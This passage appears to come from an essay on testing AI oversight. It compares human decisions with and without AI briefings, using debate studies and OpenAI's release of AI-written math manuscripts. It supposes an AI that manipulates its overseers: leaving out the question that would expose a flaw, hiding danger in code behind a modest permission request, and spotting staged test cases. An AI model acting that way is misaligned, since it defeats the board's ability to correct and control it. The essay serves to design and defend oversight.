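| Lie detection, AI right 20% of the time, accuracy undisclosed (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | 33% | About 31% | 26% |
| Lie detection, AI right 60% of the time, accuracy undisclosed (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | 33% | About 38% | 48% |
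| Claims about technology, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 50% | 41% | 58% |
| Claims about technology, single adviser (Carro and colleagues) | 50% | 51% | 49% |

Only the second row compares people who had AI with different people who did not. In the other rows, the same people answered twice, so some of the change could come from reconsidering their answers.

The first two rows suggest that research makes a large difference. The company in the earlier example would need about 9,700 requests for each version of the AI at 55% accuracy, and about 410 at 73%. But the 73% comes from only ten people, whom the researchers did not assign at random. Given how much their scores varied, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% (1,200 requests) to 82% (190 requests).

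The lie-detection results show that bad advice can hurt even people who are close to guessing. When participants did not know that the AI was right only 20% of the time, its advice lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points. At all three levels of AI accuracy, they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time and switched to its guess 22% to 25% of the time. Bhattacharya and colleagues could detect the harm despite low unaided accuracy because they knew the right answers. A trial with separate arms would need about 1,270 decisions in each arm to detect a drop in accuracy from 31% to 26%.

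Carro and colleagues recruited participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the technology. The 41% and 51% figures therefore don't show how well an ordinary group would do. The improvement after the debate was statistically significant and the small decline after the single adviser was not, but this does not establish that debate was better than the single adviser. The adviser also had to defend the false claim about as often as the true one, whereas a real AI might be right much more often.

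Seeing both sides may help most when the AI is wrong. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read AI arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the other half, but they were right more often on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

Two studies from 2024 had already shown why an unaided condition matters. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that when AI advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, stronger advisers won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges and also had them answer the questions directly. Carro and colleagues report that debate did not consistently improve on these direct answers when judges had the same information as the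 debaters. Without the direct answers, readers could easily have credited debate for accuracy that came from what the judges already knew.

### Proofs that few people can check

AI now produces mathematics that most people can't judge. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. Months earlier, OpenAI's *Our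 First Proof submissions* (2026) had described the correctness of research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day and also revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error.

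A board deciding which manuscripts to endorse could not withhold all of the AI's arguments, as the usual control condition requires, because the proofs are themselves AI-written arguments and the control arm would have nothing to judge. The board could withhold just the summaries of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI provided for ten families of results, but members without advanced training in mathematics would be guessing with or without them.

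Experts can do better, but they need time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Waiting for the outcome doesn't avoid this work, because the outcome is whether the proof is correct, and the same experts have to determine that.

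### Other help for the control arm

If unaided overseers are guessing, the company can give them help that doesn't come from the AI under oversight. This can make the comparison informative again, but the control arm then depends on whoever or whatever provides the help.

More time is the simplest kind of help. Allowing more time per decision can reduce the total time, because the company needs fewer decisions when they are more accurate. At 55% accuracy and one minute per request, the 9,700 unaided decisions for each version of the AI would take about 160 hours. At 73% accuracy and 20 minutes per request, 410 decisions would take about 137 hours. The briefed arm needs the same extra time, or the comparison will mix the effect of the briefing with the effect of the time.

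Overseers who do their own research depend on the sources they find. If the AI maintains the company's technical documentation, those sources may include the AI's own account of the code. Overseers should also finish their research before they learn what the AI recommends. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had already read the AI's answer became more confident in it after researching the question, even when it was wrong.

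A panel can be more accurate than its members, but only if they do better than chance. If each of 11 members is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time, and if they are all guessing, it is right half the time. Carro and colleagues calculated that votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before people read a debate and 65.3% of the time afterward. When participants in another part of the experiment discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy barely changed (from 63.0% to 62.2%), so panel members may do just as well voting separately.

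Choosing panel members carefully can also raise accuracy. Among the ten people who worked without AI in the study by Recchia and colleagues, two answered 90% and 88% of questions correctly, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. With 48 questions each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the observed standard deviation was 12, so some of these people were probably better researchers than others. The company could test its reviewers and divide the best ones randomly between the two panels.

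Outside experts would help most with the hardest tasks, but the company would then depend on a few people and on whoever chooses them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how OpenAI left a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of physics to a committee of five physicists. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, so other experts could not check it until then.

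Staff can write briefings that supply facts the control arm would otherwise lack, such as what the old encryption software does and why it needs replacing. But staff who can't follow the new code can't explain its risks. They may repeat the AI's own documentation or have another AI write the briefing, as some ICML reviewers used LLMs despite the ban. A small difference between the arms could then mean that the two kinds of briefing were equally misleading.

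A weaker AI model that the company trusts could examine the request instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19 with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it heard from a single adviser.

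These results suggest that the trusted model should work from the original records and never read the AI's briefing. They may exaggerate how useful the trusted model would be, because the models tested could have learned many of the answers in training, whereas no training data will cover the company's new encryption code.

Persuasive arguments don't affect a proof checker such as Lean, but people still have to make sure that it is checking the right claim. Hindustan Times reports that researchers led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with its Lean version and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The company could face a more serious mismatch if a checker showed that the new software encrypts and decrypts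 messages correctly, but nobody had used it to check who can obtain the keys.

The company could also break the request into smaller questions. Members who can't judge whether the code is safe may be able to find out whether it sends data outside the company, or whether staff could restore the old software within an hour. But if approval depends on ten such questions and members get each one right 95% of the time, they will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

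The choice of questions also matters. Recchia and colleagues gave half of the freelancers in their second study a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, and experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. GPT-4 had no reason to hide anything in that study, but an AI that wanted approval could leave out the one question that would expose a problem, so staff or outside experts should write the list.

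Test cases with known answers don't require overseers to be accurate. Staff could submit code with a deliberate weakness, along with the same code without it, and see which versions each arm approves. Staff know where the weakness is because they put it there, even if they could never have found it themselves. The test also measures unaided accuracy directly, and estimating it takes about 385 cases to be within 5 percentage points, or about 100 to be within 10.

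The company can use the results to tell overseers how reliable the AI's briefings have been. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who learned that the AI was right only 20% of the time relied on it less, and the loss in accuracy disappeared. But an AI could have a good average score and still mislead the board on rare, important requests, and the score might make members trust it more. As with other staged requests, the AI must not be able to recognize the test cases. The flaws that staff can plant may also be cruder than those a capable AI would hide.

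Test cases seem the best of these options to start with, because the company can also use them to find out whether extra time, a panel or a trusted model improves the control arm's judgment.

### Whether the design expires

Even with this help, AI may eventually take on so many tasks beyond human judgment that unaided decisions are no longer useful as a comparison. A more capable AI doesn't make people worse at judging the same request, but it can do harder work and submit requests that they understand less well. Suppose overseers judge 80% of routine requests correctly without a briefing and guess on a new, more technical kind. If a share h of all requests is of the new kind, then

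2a₀ − 1 = 0.6 × (1 − h),

and the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − h)². When half of the requests are technical, the company needs about four times as many, and when 90% are technical, it needs about 100 times as many. It could analyse the routine requests separately, but it would then learn nothing about the technical ones.

Research on oversight partly supports this argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games and found that success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. But Recchia and colleagues point out that, in the same study, judges of debates about reading comprehension and factual knowledge did not become less successful as the debaters got stronger. The questions did not get harder as the debaters improved, however, so this result is little evidence about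 oversight of an AI that moves on to more difficult work.

Some of the advantages people have now may also be temporary. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest, a strategy that would help less as models learned more. In their own first study, many people who overcame a wrong answer from the AI did so by getting it to contradict itself. An AI skilled at deception would be harder to catch this way.

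However, many oversight decisions concern the AI's goals and permissions, which people can judge without understanding all of its work. The board doesn't have to understand the encryption code to decide whether the AI may install it unsupervised, hold the keys or delete the old version. Some criticism of OpenAI's mathematics release likewise didn't depend on whether a particular proof was correct. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wanted it to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve.

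This reply is persuasive for some permissions, but the boundary between permission and technical detail is not always clear. Two database columns may look harmless to the board, while a capable AI could combine them with other data to identify customers. The board would then be confident and wrong, which is worse than guessing. If its unaided accuracy were 40%, it would disagree with the briefed panel on 59% of requests when the panel was 95% accurate, but on only 55% when the panel was 75% accurate, so better briefings would look more suspicious. An AI could also ask for a modest permission that the board understands and hide the danger in code that the board doesn't understand.

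The company can look for this boundary by letting board members say when they are guessing. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, unaided accuracy was 55% overall but 60% on questions where participants said they were doing more than guessing. The company needs about a quarter as many decisions at 60% accuracy as at 55%, so excluding guesses would reduce the total number of decisions needed if guesses made up less than three quarters of the answers. The results would then apply only to requests that board members felt able to judge, and an AI could manipulate the board on other requests without affecting the results.

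The design will therefore probably stop working for some kinds of request long before others. If the board decides 1,000 requests of one kind a month, comparing two versions of the AI by how often the panels disagree takes about five months at 60% unaided accuracy and more than 19 months at 55%. By then the company may have replaced both versions. Once test cases show that unaided accuracy on a kind of request has fallen much below 60%, the company should stop treating agreement between the panels as evidence that the briefings are sound. It can still ask the board to judge whether a requested change is reversible, and refuse any irreversible change until someone independent of the AI can check it.
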